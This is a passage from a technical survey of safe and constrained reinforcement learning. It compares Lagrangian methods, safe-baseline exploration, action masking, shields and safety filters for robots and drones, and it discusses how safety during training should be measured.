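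Müller and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward and constraint conflict, because otherwise a policy can easily satisfy both and nothing oscillates. The ordinary multiplier method kept exceeding the limit throughout the run, while the regularised version's oscillations died down. Changing the learning rate changed how fast the ordinary method oscillated but did not make the oscillations smaller. Stooke and colleagues did see smaller oscillations in Safety Gym with a higher learning rate for the multiplier, but the two experiments are not quite comparable, because Müller and colleagues used one learning rate for both the policy and the multiplier.

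The ordinary method did better on the weak totals, so a researcher who compared only those totals would have picked the method that never stopped breaking the limit. The regularised method's advantage depended on settings chosen by experiment. With the settings from the proof, the advantage took many episodes to appear.

### From an open problem to the square-root rate

Efroni and colleagues already had methods with strong guarantees, but these used linear programming instead of a multiplier. Before each episode, the learner works out which versions of the environment are consistent with its data, then solves the whole constrained problem for the most favourable one. Because it solves for reward and cost together, it can directly return a policy such as "take each route half of the time". It still exceeds the limit while it learns, since it underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, but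 these errors shrink as data accumulates. The strong total grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$.

The drawback is that the learner has to solve a large program again before every episode. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the program has on the order of $S^2AH$ variables. A task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps would need about 500 million, or about 500,000 in a simpler version of the program. Most practical algorithms are based on multiplier methods, which avoid these programs, but Efroni and colleagues left open whether those methods could have strong guarantees too.

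Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave the first positive answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They used an *augmented* Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the overrun. The extra curvature lets the latest policy converge, and the strong totals for cost and reward grow like $\sqrt{K}$. However, the designer has to supply a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit and know the margin. For a racing car that must stay on its track, Müller and colleagues suggest a policy that stays within the boundaries but may be very slow. The learner runs this policy for a preliminary phase, and when the margin is small, halving it makes the required phase about four times as long.

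The regularised method of 2024 does not require knowing such a policy. Its proof assumes only that one exists, although the recommended settings depend on the size of that policy's margin. But its guarantee is much weaker and allows totals to grow like $K^{0.93}$.

Later in 2024, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), recovered the square-root rate with an efficient multiplier method. Their multiplier has only two values. It is zero if the current policy's estimated cost is within the limit, and a large constant if not. Suppose the constant is 2 for the delivery robot. The robot's score is then

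$$\begin{cases} 40 + 30x & \text{if } x \le 1/2,\\ 60 - 10x & \text{if } x > 1/2, \end{cases}$$

which peaks at 55 when $x = 1/2$. A fixed penalty could never single out this mixture, because it charges for every violation. This one charges only for expected cost above the limit. The designer has to tell the algorithm how far below the limit the safest policy can stay, because the large constant depends on that margin.

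The table shows the total that each rate gives over a long run. It sets all constant factors to 1, so the totals are useful for comparing rates but not for predicting violations.

| Growth of the strong total | Who proved it for a multiplier method | Total after a million episodes | How much longer a run must be to halve the average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ (steady oscillation) | – | 1,000,000 | No length is enough |
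| $K^{0.93}$ | Müller and colleagues, 2024 | about 380,000 | about 20,000 times |
| $\sqrt{K}$ | Müller and colleagues, 2023; Stradi and colleagues | 1,000 | 4 times |

If the bound grows more slowly than $K$, the share of episodes with an overrun above a given size eventually shrinks to zero. But over a million episodes, the 2024 rate of $K^{0.93}$ would still allow an overrun of 1 or more in 38% of them, compared with 0.1% at the square-root rate.

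A square-root rate does not guarantee that the latest policy is safe. A robot that exceeded its limit by 10 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have a strong total of about $10\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes, but it would never stop exceeding the limit. A designer who ended training on one of those episodes would be left with an unsafe policy.

These guarantees also say little about the start of training. The full bound for the linear-programming method is proportional to

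$$\sqrt{S N H^4 K} + \bigl(\sqrt{N} + H\bigr) H^2 S A ,$$

where $N$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Take a small problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which any state can follow any other. Even with constant and logarithmic factors left out, the bound is larger than the worst possible total for roughly the first 18,000 episodes. The learner could break the constraint on every step until then without contradicting the theorem.

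### A total that almost stops growing

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines regularisation with a safety margin that shrinks during training. Its method, FlexDOME, trains against a limit of $d - \epsilon_k$ in episode $k$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the margin. If regularisation leaves the delivery robot 0.15 over whatever limit it trains on, then with a margin of 0.2 it trains on a limit of 9.8 and settles at a cost of 9.95, just under the real limit of 10.

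Earlier work used margins to control the weak total, which only requires the sum of the margins to offset the sum of the errors. To control the strong total, the margin must cover the error in each episode, so it must not shrink faster than the errors do. FlexDOME reduces its margin in proportion to $k^{-1/6}$. Zuo and colleagues prove that the strong total for cost then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, and that the latest policy converges. They describe FlexDOME as the first multiplier method with both properties. However, reward improves more slowly, and its strong regret may grow like $K^{5/6}$. At that rate, halving the average shortfall in reward takes a run 64 times as long, compared with 4 times at the square-root rate.

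An "almost constant" number of violations can still be large. The proof sets aside an initial stretch of training in which the margin may be too large for any policy to meet, and it assumes the worst possible overrun in each of those episodes. The length of this stretch grows at least with the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, and even for five steps, $5^9$ is nearly two million. The theorem therefore limits violations after this stretch but puts almost no limit on them during it.

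The experiments look much better than this. On random problems with 20 states, FlexDOME's strong total stayed nearly flat, while those of an ordinary multiplier and an earlier regularised method kept rising. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because the full margin was too conservative. The results support combining a margin with regularisation, but they don't test the version the theorem covers.

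Others have returned to the augmented Lagrangian. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that the latest solution's constraint error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ updates of the multiplier, as long as each update is accurate enough.

### Starting from a safe baseline

None of these methods keeps every episode within the limit. Müller and colleagues (2024) point out that no method could without further assumptions, because a learner with no information about its environment cannot identify an unsafe action before trying it.

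The most common extra assumption is a *safe baseline policy*, which the designer supplies along with its expected cost $b$, where $b$ is below $d$. The baseline can be bad at the task. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2022), in *DOPE*, show how to improve on it without any overrun. Their method runs the baseline alone for a fixed number of episodes and records what happens. After that, it calculates a new policy before every episode, using different attitudes to reward and cost:

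- It is pessimistic about cost. It adds an amount to each action's estimated cost that shrinks as the robot gains experience with that action, and the policy has to meet the limit with these inflated costs.
- It is optimistic about reward. It adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, since pessimism about cost would otherwise keep the robot on the baseline. It also plans with the most favourable model of the environment that fits the data.

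The pessimism is large enough to cover errors in that favourable model. With high probability, every policy the robot runs therefore has an expected cost within the limit, and the reward regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

The delivery robot shows how exploration can be safe in this sense. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the baseline is the safe route with a cost of 0, and the robot has never tried a certain side street. The robot must assume that the street could cause a violation on all 1,000 steps. If it takes the street in 1% of episodes and the safe route otherwise, its expected cost is at most 10, so the policy is acceptable. If the baseline's cost were 9 instead, the robot could take the street only about once in 1,000 episodes.

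A baseline close to the limit therefore slows learning down. In the theory, the length of the baseline phase is proportional to $1/(d-b)^2$ and the bound on reward regret to $1/(d-b)$. With a limit of 10, this gives:

| Baseline's expected cost | Baseline phase, relative to a cost of 0 | Bound on reward regret, relative to a cost of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 9 | 100 times | 10 times |
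| 9.9 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Contrary to this pattern, Bura and colleagues found in their experiments that baselines closer to the limit gave modestly lower reward regret. One likely reason is that a less cautious baseline earns more reward while the robot is still using it. The bound describes the worst case, and their test problems were apparently far from it.

In one of those problems, a base station streams media to a device and may use its fast service for at most five of the ten steps in an episode, on average. The optimistic linear-programming method of Efroni and colleagues learned fastest but clearly broke this limit while learning. DOPE never broke it. An earlier pessimistic method, OptPess-LP, was also safe but stayed with its baseline for so long that it learned very slowly. The problem has only 21 states and two actions, and the baseline uses the fast service for one step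 per episode on average. Even so, the theoretical formula for the length of the baseline phase, $S^2AH^4/(d-b)^2$, gives about 550,000 episodes before constant and logarithmic factors.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tightens DOPE's estimates and reduces the bound on reward regret by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or 10 for episodes of 100 steps. The bound depends on the baseline's margin as before. The paper also identifies a small flaw in DOPE's proof, which requires that the allowance for uncertainty never grow as data comes in. DOPE's original formula could violate this requirement, so the paper replaces it with one that always meets it.

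### Starting from a model of the dangers

A designer may know what is dangerous without knowing how to do the task. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses such knowledge in place of a baseline. Its examples include a robot arm that overheats if it moves too often and a mobile robot that must avoid stairs. To keep the arm cool, the learner needs to know how often the motor has run recently, but not where the arm is supposed to reach.

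The designer writes a simplified model that contains only the features relevant to safety. The model may treat two situations as the same only if every action has the same cost in both and leads to the same simplified situations with the same probabilities. For the delivery robot, the model could include the pedestrian areas and how the robot moves, but leave out where the parcels are.

The learner then calculates two policies. The first bases its actions only on the simplified model. The learner can calculate this policy's expected cost exactly from that model, so the policy is safe from the first episode, but Simão and colleagues note that it may never be optimal. For example, the delivery robot would ignore the parcels when choosing its streets. The second policy uses all the information and can become optimal, but its cost depends on parts of the environment that the robot is still learning.

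Before each episode, the learner calculates the highest expected cost the full policy could have in any environment consistent with the data. If this is within the limit, the robot runs the full policy, and otherwise it runs the simplified one. Simão and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot then has no overruns. In their experiments, they used narrower ranges of uncertainty than the proof requires, which let the robot switch to the full policy sooner but weakened the guarantee. They give no bound on how much reward the robot loses before it switches.

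The proof assumes the simplified model is correct. If the designer forgets a pedestrian area, the robot can drive through it in every episode without recording a violation.

### What zero overrun still allows

All of these proofs assume a finite and fairly small number of states, because the learner keeps a separate count for each combination of state and action. A robot with ten sensors that each distinguish ten levels has ten billion states, and DOPE's baseline phase would lengthen with the square of that number. Bura and colleagues present their work as basic theory and leave for later the larger problems in which a neural network has to generalise between states.

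The other limitation would remain even if the methods scaled up. Strong regret prevents cancellation between policies, but a policy's expected cost is an average over the episodes it could produce. Suppose the delivery robot stops alternating and tosses a coin before each episode to choose its route. Its policy is now the same every time and has an expected cost of exactly 10, so its strong total after 1,000 episodes is zero, compared with 5,000 for the alternating robot. Yet both robots commit about 10,000 violations, with 20 in about half of each robot's episodes.

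Meeting the limit on average while exceeding it in some episodes can even be optimal. One of Simão and colleagues' test problems has a short path near a cliff and a longer one further away. The best policy that meets the limit takes each path half of the time, because always taking the shorter one would exceed the limit.

Müller and colleagues justify the strong total by saying that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in another. That is a good argument against the weak total, but it applies just as well to a single policy that crashes in some episodes and drives cautiously in the rest. With a limit of 10, a policy could commit 1,000 violations in one episode in every hundred and none in the others, and still have zero overrun. The limit guarantees only that at most a tenth of episodes have 100 or more violations.

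## Hard limits on individual actions

A limit of 10 violations per episode makes no sense for a rule such as "never hit a person". Such a rule is a *hard limit*, which must hold at every step of every episode. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, write it as

$$\Pr(c_t > 0 \text{ for some step } t) = 0 .$$

A hard limit on entering pedestrian areas rules out the delivery robot's fast route and any policy that sometimes takes it, so the best remaining policy is to always take the safe route.

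### A cost limit of zero

A CMDP can express a hard limit if the cost limit $d$ is zero. Cost is never negative, so no episode can offset the cost of another, and a policy meets the limit only if an episode has zero cost with probability 1. A policy that commits one violation per thousand episodes has an expected cost of 0.001, which exceeds the limit.

This applies only to a policy that meets the limit, not to the policies tried earlier in training. Wagner and colleagues say so explicitly, assuming that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting and leaving safe exploration out of scope. Testing also cannot confirm that an expected cost is exactly zero. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has about an 8% chance of completing fifty test episodes without a violation.

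A limit of zero also makes the usual algorithms work worse. The multiplier λ falls only when cost is below the limit $d$, which cannot happen when $d$ is zero. If λ gets high enough to make the delivery robot stand still, it stays at that value and the robot does not start moving again.

CPO has a different weakness: its recovery step considers only cost. Suppose the way to a customer includes a crossing that the robot handles badly at first. Avoiding the crossing cuts cost fastest, so the robot may never learn to use it safely. Wagner and colleagues prove this happens in a small example. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction (75% in their main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost and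 to the highest reward possible at that cost.

The method was tested on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with 20 million training steps and five random seeds. The competing methods had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, with the average return in brackets.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 100% (860) | 100% (880) | 58% (890) |
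| Car Circle | 99% (7.5) | 99% (0.96) | 86% (8.7) |
| Point Goal | 68% (2.4) | 86% (−1.5) | 47% (2.8) |
| Car Goal | 66% (2.1) | 82% (−0.89) | 45% (2.6) |

SB-TRPO combined safety with useful work better than the other methods on most tasks, but on the harder ones it was far from meeting a hard limit. Its average cost on Car Goal was 18, below the usual limit of 25, yet a third of its episodes contained violations, and those episodes had an average cost of about 53. Wagner and colleagues note that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and recommend adding safeguards when the controller goes into use. The safeguards described below check individual actions, so they can also work during training.

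### Masking forbidden actions

If a robot chooses from a short list of actions, a program can remove the forbidden ones first. Huang and Ontañón (2020) explain how this *action masking* works in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. The policy network gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If four actions have equal scores, each gets a probability of 0.25. To forbid the third action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

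Masking also affects what the network learns. Suppose the first action earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update raises the first score by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25, all multiplied by the learning rate. With the mask, it raises the first score by 0.67 and lowers the two other permitted scores by 0.33 each, but leaves the forbidden action's score unchanged, so the network learns nothing about whether that action is a good idea.

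Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a simplified strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. Most possible commands are invalid, for example because they address a unit that does not exist. On the largest map, only about 2 of the 576 locations a command can address contain a usable unit. With masking, the program earned the full return of 40 on all four map sizes. With a fixed penalty for invalid commands instead, it earned at most 0.5 on the largest map. At penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, it stopped addressing invalid units but harvested almost nothing. Invalid commands only wasted time, so the experiment is evidence about learning, not about preventing harm.

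*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why penalties can do so badly. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so training that discourages an action in one place also discourages it elsewhere. In a dungeon game, for example, "descend" works only on a staircase, and training may have made it very unlikely by the time the player first reaches one. The paper proves that, in a simplified network, the probability of such an action falls at least exponentially as this suppression accumulates. Masking avoids the problem because it does not push down the scores of forbidden actions.

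Masking is harder when commands are continuous, as with a motor. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, no efficient general algorithm for masking exists unless the set of safe commands is close to a box, with an independent range for each motor. A mask also has to take effect early enough, because forbidding the final step into a pedestrian area does not help if the robot is already going too fast to stop.

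### Computing a shield from a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by planning ahead. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment that must allow for everything the real environment might do.

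Before training, a program treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the robot cannot avoid a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. From any remaining state, the robot can stay safe forever. A *shield* then permits only actions that keep the robot in these states.

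Suppose the delivery robot can change its speed by at most 1 on each step, then moves as many squares as its new speed. At speed 3 it needs three free squares to stop, because it moves two squares after slowing to speed 2, one after slowing to speed 1, and then halts. If it is moving at speed 3 with only two free squares before a pedestrian area, it has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. The program marks this state in advance, so the shield blocks the action that would lead to it.

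A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, as a mask does, or it can wait for the learner to choose an action and replace it only if it is unsafe. Either way, the robot can still take any action that is safe according to the model. The protection works from the first episode, however bad the policy is, as long as the model is right. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as where the parcels are.

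### Making the smallest safe correction

When commands are continuous, a safety filter can look for the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe the underlying idea of safety as *forward invariance*: a system that starts inside a safe set never leaves it. A *barrier function* $h(x)$ gives each state $x$ a number that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. A typical filter solves this problem at every step:

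$$\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \le -\alpha\, h(x) .$$

Here $u$ is the command, $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ changes under that command, and α is a positive constant. The value of $h$ can rise quickly deep inside the safe set but cannot rise at all at the edge.

For example, let $h$ be the negative of the delivery robot's distance from a pedestrian area in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. If the robot controls its speed directly, it may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. If the policy outputs a speed of 3 metres per second from 4 metres away, the filter reduces it to 2.

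A *predictive filter* plans ahead during operation, which avoids the difficulty of finding a barrier function for a complicated machine. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses one on a simulated drone. At each step, the filter searches for a plan of 20 commands, covering 0.4 seconds, whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The plan must keep the drone within its limits throughout, even if the model is wrong by the largest error the designers allow for. It must also end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. The filter sends only the first command, then plans again at the next step.

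### A safety layer learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid writing a full model of the machine. They predict only a *safety signal*, a measurable quantity such as temperature or closeness to a wall, one step ahead:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a .$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the signal now, $\bar c(s')$ is the signal after action $a$, and $g(s)$ is a list of numbers from a small neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the smallest correction that keeps the signal at or below its limit $C$:

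$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top a + \bar c(s) - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \lambda g .$$

Suppose the signal is 0.7, the limit is 1.0, and $g$ is (0.4, 0.2). The policy proposes motor commands of (0.9, 0.6). The predicted signal is

$$0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1.18,$$

which is 0.18 too high. Since $g^\top g = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2$, λ is 0.18/0.2, or 0.9. The safety layer subtracts 0.9 × (0.4, 0.2) and sends (0.54, 0.42) to the motors. The predicted signal is now exactly 1.0. The first motor's command changes twice as much because it has twice the effect on the signal.

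When there are several safety signals, the formula assumes that at most one needs correction at a time. The prediction model also has no term for momentum, so if the command is zero, it predicts that the signal will stay the same, even for a spaceship drifting towards a wall. Dalal and colleagues allow for this by starting corrections some distance before the real boundary. They restrict the method to systems in which one or a few corrections are enough to avoid danger.

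To train the prediction network, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending any episode in which the robot broke a limit. The results exclude the violations in these episodes. They argue that companies often already have suitable logs, and that a cautious backup controller usually takes over when a real system nears its limits.

### No penalty, a tuned penalty and the safety layer

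Dalal and colleagues compared the layer with reward penalties on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. All versions used the learning algorithm DDPG. The penalised version lost points whenever it came close to a boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for this penalty zone, with ten seeds each, and used the best width for each task.

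At every width, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width varied between tasks without a clear pattern. With the safety layer, no counted episode ended in a violation across ten seeds of each of the four tasks. The count covers one evaluation episode after each training episode, so it does not directly measure violations in the training episodes.

The layer also helped the robots learn. On the ball tasks, penalties improved returns, but the safety layer improved them more. On the spaceship tasks, DDPG without a penalty failed to learn, and the tuned penalty made returns strongly negative. Only the version with the layer learned to reach the target. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the tasks. Touching a wall ended the episode and the spaceship earned reward only at the target, so a ship that kept crashing rarely earned any. The layer might speed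 up learning less in a task where a violation does not stop the robot. The version with the layer also had 1,000 extra episodes of data.

### Filtering throughout training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their simulated drone with PPO to follow a figure-eight path, using five seeds. They measured the share of all training steps on which the drone broke any limit on its position, speed, tilt or rotation. Without a filter or a penalty, the share was 82.8%. With penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per violation, it was 78.0%, 67.0% and 74.5% respectively. With a filter, it was about 0.2%.

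The unfiltered figures count even a slight excess as a violation, so they are not crash rates. The task also encouraged violations, since the permitted area was 5% smaller than the path the drone was rewarded for following, and tracking that path perfectly would have broken the limits. The comparison is still informative because the filtered drone had the same incentive.

The filtered drone still violated constraints in 0.22% of steps because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allowed the filter to exceed a limit, at a high penalty, so that it could always find an answer. With 250 steps per episode, that is about one violation every two episodes. This is a large improvement, but the limit is not strictly hard.

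They also started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. With the filter, each training step took about five times as long in this simulator. However, the fastest-learning unfiltered version needed 1.8 times as many steps as the fastest-learning filtered one to pass a return of 200, out of a possible 250.

### Where does the safety information come from?

Like methods that start from a safe baseline policy, all these filters need information that an untrained policy lacks, and the quality of that information limits how well they protect.

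Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show how a filter performs when its model is less accurate. They used a second simulation, with random variation and sensor noise, to train controllers that would later fly a real drone. The filter used a simpler model, whose largest measured error was 0.127, but they designed it for errors of up to 0.052 because they considered the larger ones outliers. The share of steps with a violation rose from about 0.2% to between 2.7% and 11.9%, depending on a training setting. An unfiltered drone with a penalty of 1 had violations on 14.3% of steps, about five times the rate of the best filtered version but only slightly more than the worst.

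A filter may not need anyone to specify which states are dangerous. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* describes SAVMPC, which allows an action only if it finds a way for the robot to undo it. SAVMPC simulates the proposed action, then searches for commands that would return the robot to roughly where it was. If it finds none, the policy proposes another action, and after a set number of failures SAVMPC ends the episode and resets the robot.

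This works if dangerous states are irreversible. A robot that has fallen into a sinkhole cannot get out, so any state from which it can return to safe ground must be safe. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, ordinary PPO broke the safety limit in 77.3% of episodes. PPO with SAVMPC never broke it, and its final reward was nearly the same, at 534 compared with 542 for ordinary PPO. Two earlier methods that had to learn which actions were reversible broke the limit in 35.1% and 58.5% of episodes.

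The assumption does not suit every safety rule. The delivery robot can drive into a pedestrian area and back out, so SAVMPC would allow it to enter. SAVMPC would also reject harmless actions that the robot cannot undo, such as handing over a parcel. It still needs an accurate simulator, although nobody has to label the dangers in it.

### When there is no safe action

A filter cannot output a safe command if none exists, which can happen when a robot is already moving too fast or when avoiding one obstacle means hitting another. Kushwaha and Biron list this as an open problem for barrier-function filters, along with *deadlock*, in which a robot stays safe but stops making progress. For example, if the policy keeps steering straight at an obstacle, the closest safe command may be to stand still, and the filter will output that command at every step.

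A shield avoids the first problem by keeping the robot out of states with no safe way out, if the robot starts in a good state and the model is right. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead relaxed the limits when necessary, which led to a few violations. A third option is to prove that a safe command always exists, as *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) does for its filter. The proof assumes that only one obstacle is dangerous at a time, that time steps are extremely short, and that the robot can always accelerate and turn as needed within known bounds. These assumptions suit a wheeled robot among scattered obstacles better than a walking robot in a crowd.

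### Caution and learning

A filter that is too strict may block the actions a robot needs for its task. If the delivery robot's filter required a wide margin around pedestrian areas, it could block the safe route as well as the fast one.

A setting in SAVMPC determines how close the robot must be able to get to its previous position for an action to count as reversible. A looser setting rejects fewer safe actions but is more likely to approve an unsafe one. In a test with 15 obstacles and 300,000 short random drives, the stricter of two settings rejected 264,064 safe actions and the looser one rejected 27,974. The test included at most three million actions, so these are at least 8.8% and 0.9% of the total. Neither setting approved an unsafe action.

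Caution seems to have lowered reward in a navigation task, where PPO reached a final reward of 959 without a filter and 843 with SAVMPC. False alarms cannot explain the whole difference, because the reward was 782 with a filter that was given the exact set of unsafe states. But in the experiments by Dalal and colleagues and by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, filters sped up learning by keeping the robot away from states where it had little to gain. Whether a filter helps or hinders therefore depends on how close the useful behaviour lies to the limits.

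### Policies that depend on their filter

A filter can also prevent a policy from learning to be safe. Suppose that whenever the delivery robot tries to enter a pedestrian area, the filter steers it onto the adjacent street. The robot earns the same reward whether it proposes the street or the pedestrian area, so training does not teach it to prefer the street. If someone later removes the filter, the robot may drive into the pedestrian area.

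When the mask was removed in the strategy game, the return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, and the program addressed invalid units about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest training the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns with the mask, so that it can use its own predictions when the true mask is not available. In their game experiments, the program scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with the true mask. A wrong prediction could still allow a forbidden action.

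With continuous commands, designers can subtract a *correction penalty* from the reward whenever the safety filter changes the policy's command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the squared size of the correction, multiplied by a weight. They then tested the final policies with the filter on and off.

| How the drone trained | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
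| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

No policy broke a limit in the tests while the filter was on, but every policy did with it off, though less often when trained with a higher weight. The policy with the best return under the filter could barely fly without it. With a weight of 10, average return no longer depended on the filter, but the policy still broke limits without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that dependence is harmless if the filter always stays on. That is reasonable for a drone that can run the filter in flight, but less so if the filter needs a simulator that is too slow or expensive to use outside training.

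### Learning from imagined costs

*Learn With Imagination* addresses this second situation with a method called S-3PO. It uses the simulator to calculate what would have happened without the correction. A *safety index* φ measures how dangerous a state is. If the policy proposes $a$ and the filter replaces it with $a^*$, the *imagined cost* is

$$\Delta\phi = \phi(\text{next state after } a) - \phi(\text{next state after } a^*) .$$

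In S-3PO, the robot never carries out the dangerous action, but training still uses a score for how dangerous it would have been. S-3PO limits the highest value of this imagined cost in each episode, aiming for an average of zero across episodes.

The imagined cost measures danger more directly than the size of the correction does. In the numerical example above, the safety layer changed the command by 0.40 in total to remove an excess of 0.18. If the motors had twice as much effect on the signal, a change of 0.20 would be enough. A penalty on the squared correction would then be a quarter as large, although the danger was the same. The imagined cost would be 0.18 in both cases. On the one task where Sun, Li and colleagues compared the two signals, training with imagined costs led to a lower cost rate.

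They also compared S-3PO with TRPO, using the same filter. The results below come from the end of training and average only two seeds. An intervention is a step on which the filter changed the command.

| Robot and obstacles | Method | Cost per episode, filter on | Cost per episode, filter off | Interventions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, eight pillars | TRPO with filter | 0.07 | 0.69 | 352 |
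| | S-3PO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 23 |
| Point, eight hazards | TRPO with filter | 0.02 | 0.09 | 343 |
| | S-3PO | 0.00 | 0.17 | 34 |
| Four-legged, one hazard | TRPO with filter | 0.35 | 0.38 | 28 |
| | S-3PO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| Two-legged, one hazard | TRPO with filter | 0.21 | 0.35 | 32 |
| | S-3PO | 0.27 | 0.34 | 32 |

S-3PO nearly eliminated dependence on the filter in the pillar task and for the four-legged robot, though its return without the filter in the pillar task was 22% lower than TRPO's. With eight hazards, it needed far fewer interventions than TRPO but had a higher cost once the filter was off. It made almost no difference for the two-legged robot.

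### What a record of zero violations can hide

Suppose two delivery robots train with the same perfect filter. One proposes to enter a pedestrian area 20 times per episode, and the other never does. Both record zero violations, but only the second has learned to drive safely, which a count of the filter's interventions would show. Tracking that count over time also shows whether a policy is improving. In the navigation task, SAVMPC ended episodes often at first and less often later.

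A low intervention count is harder to interpret. With TRPO, the filter changed the four-legged robot's commands on only 28 of every 1,000 steps, far fewer than in the pillar task. Yet the robot's cost was high with the filter on or off, so the filter was probably missing or failing to prevent much of the danger. With a cautious filter, by contrast, many interventions may be false alarms. The count also depends on the filter's design. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that filters which made the smallest safe correction intervened more often than filters which substituted a different safe action. The units also differ, since SAVMPC's count is of abandoned episodes and S-3PO's is of corrected steps.

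Studies that use a filter should therefore report violations with the filter on, the number of interventions, and violations with the filter off. If a reliable filter never intervenes, switching it off under the same conditions changes nothing. If it intervenes even occasionally, the effect of switching it off is hard to predict, because one uncorrected mistake can put the robot in a situation it never encountered in training. Imagined costs don't capture this effect because they cover only one step. A test with the filter off does, but designers usually have to run it in a simulator to avoid the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

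## Measures of safety before convergence

Intervention counts are available only for controllers that have a filter. For any controller, researchers can record how much each training step violates the constraints, but they then have to summarize millions of values in a few numbers. Two reasonable summaries can rank the same two training runs in opposite orders.

### One run, several verdicts

Suppose the delivery robot's episodes last 400 steps, its limit is 10 violations per episode, and it trains for ten blocks of 100 episodes. It averages 40 violations per episode in the first block, then 32, 24, 16 and 12 in the next four, and 8 in each of the last five blocks.

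Most studies report the *final-policy cost*, the average over $n$ test episodes of the last policy, where $C_i$ is the total cost of test episode $i$:

$$\hat J_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i .$$

Here it is 8, so the robot counts as safe. This measure leaves out everything that happened before the last policy.

The cost rate covers the whole run:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total training steps}} = \frac{16{,}400}{400{,}000} = 0.041 .$$

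A robot exactly at its limit would have a cost rate of 10/400, or 0.025.

In their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues use *cumulative violation*, which includes only cost above the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(0,\; \hat C(t) - d\bigr)\, dt .$$

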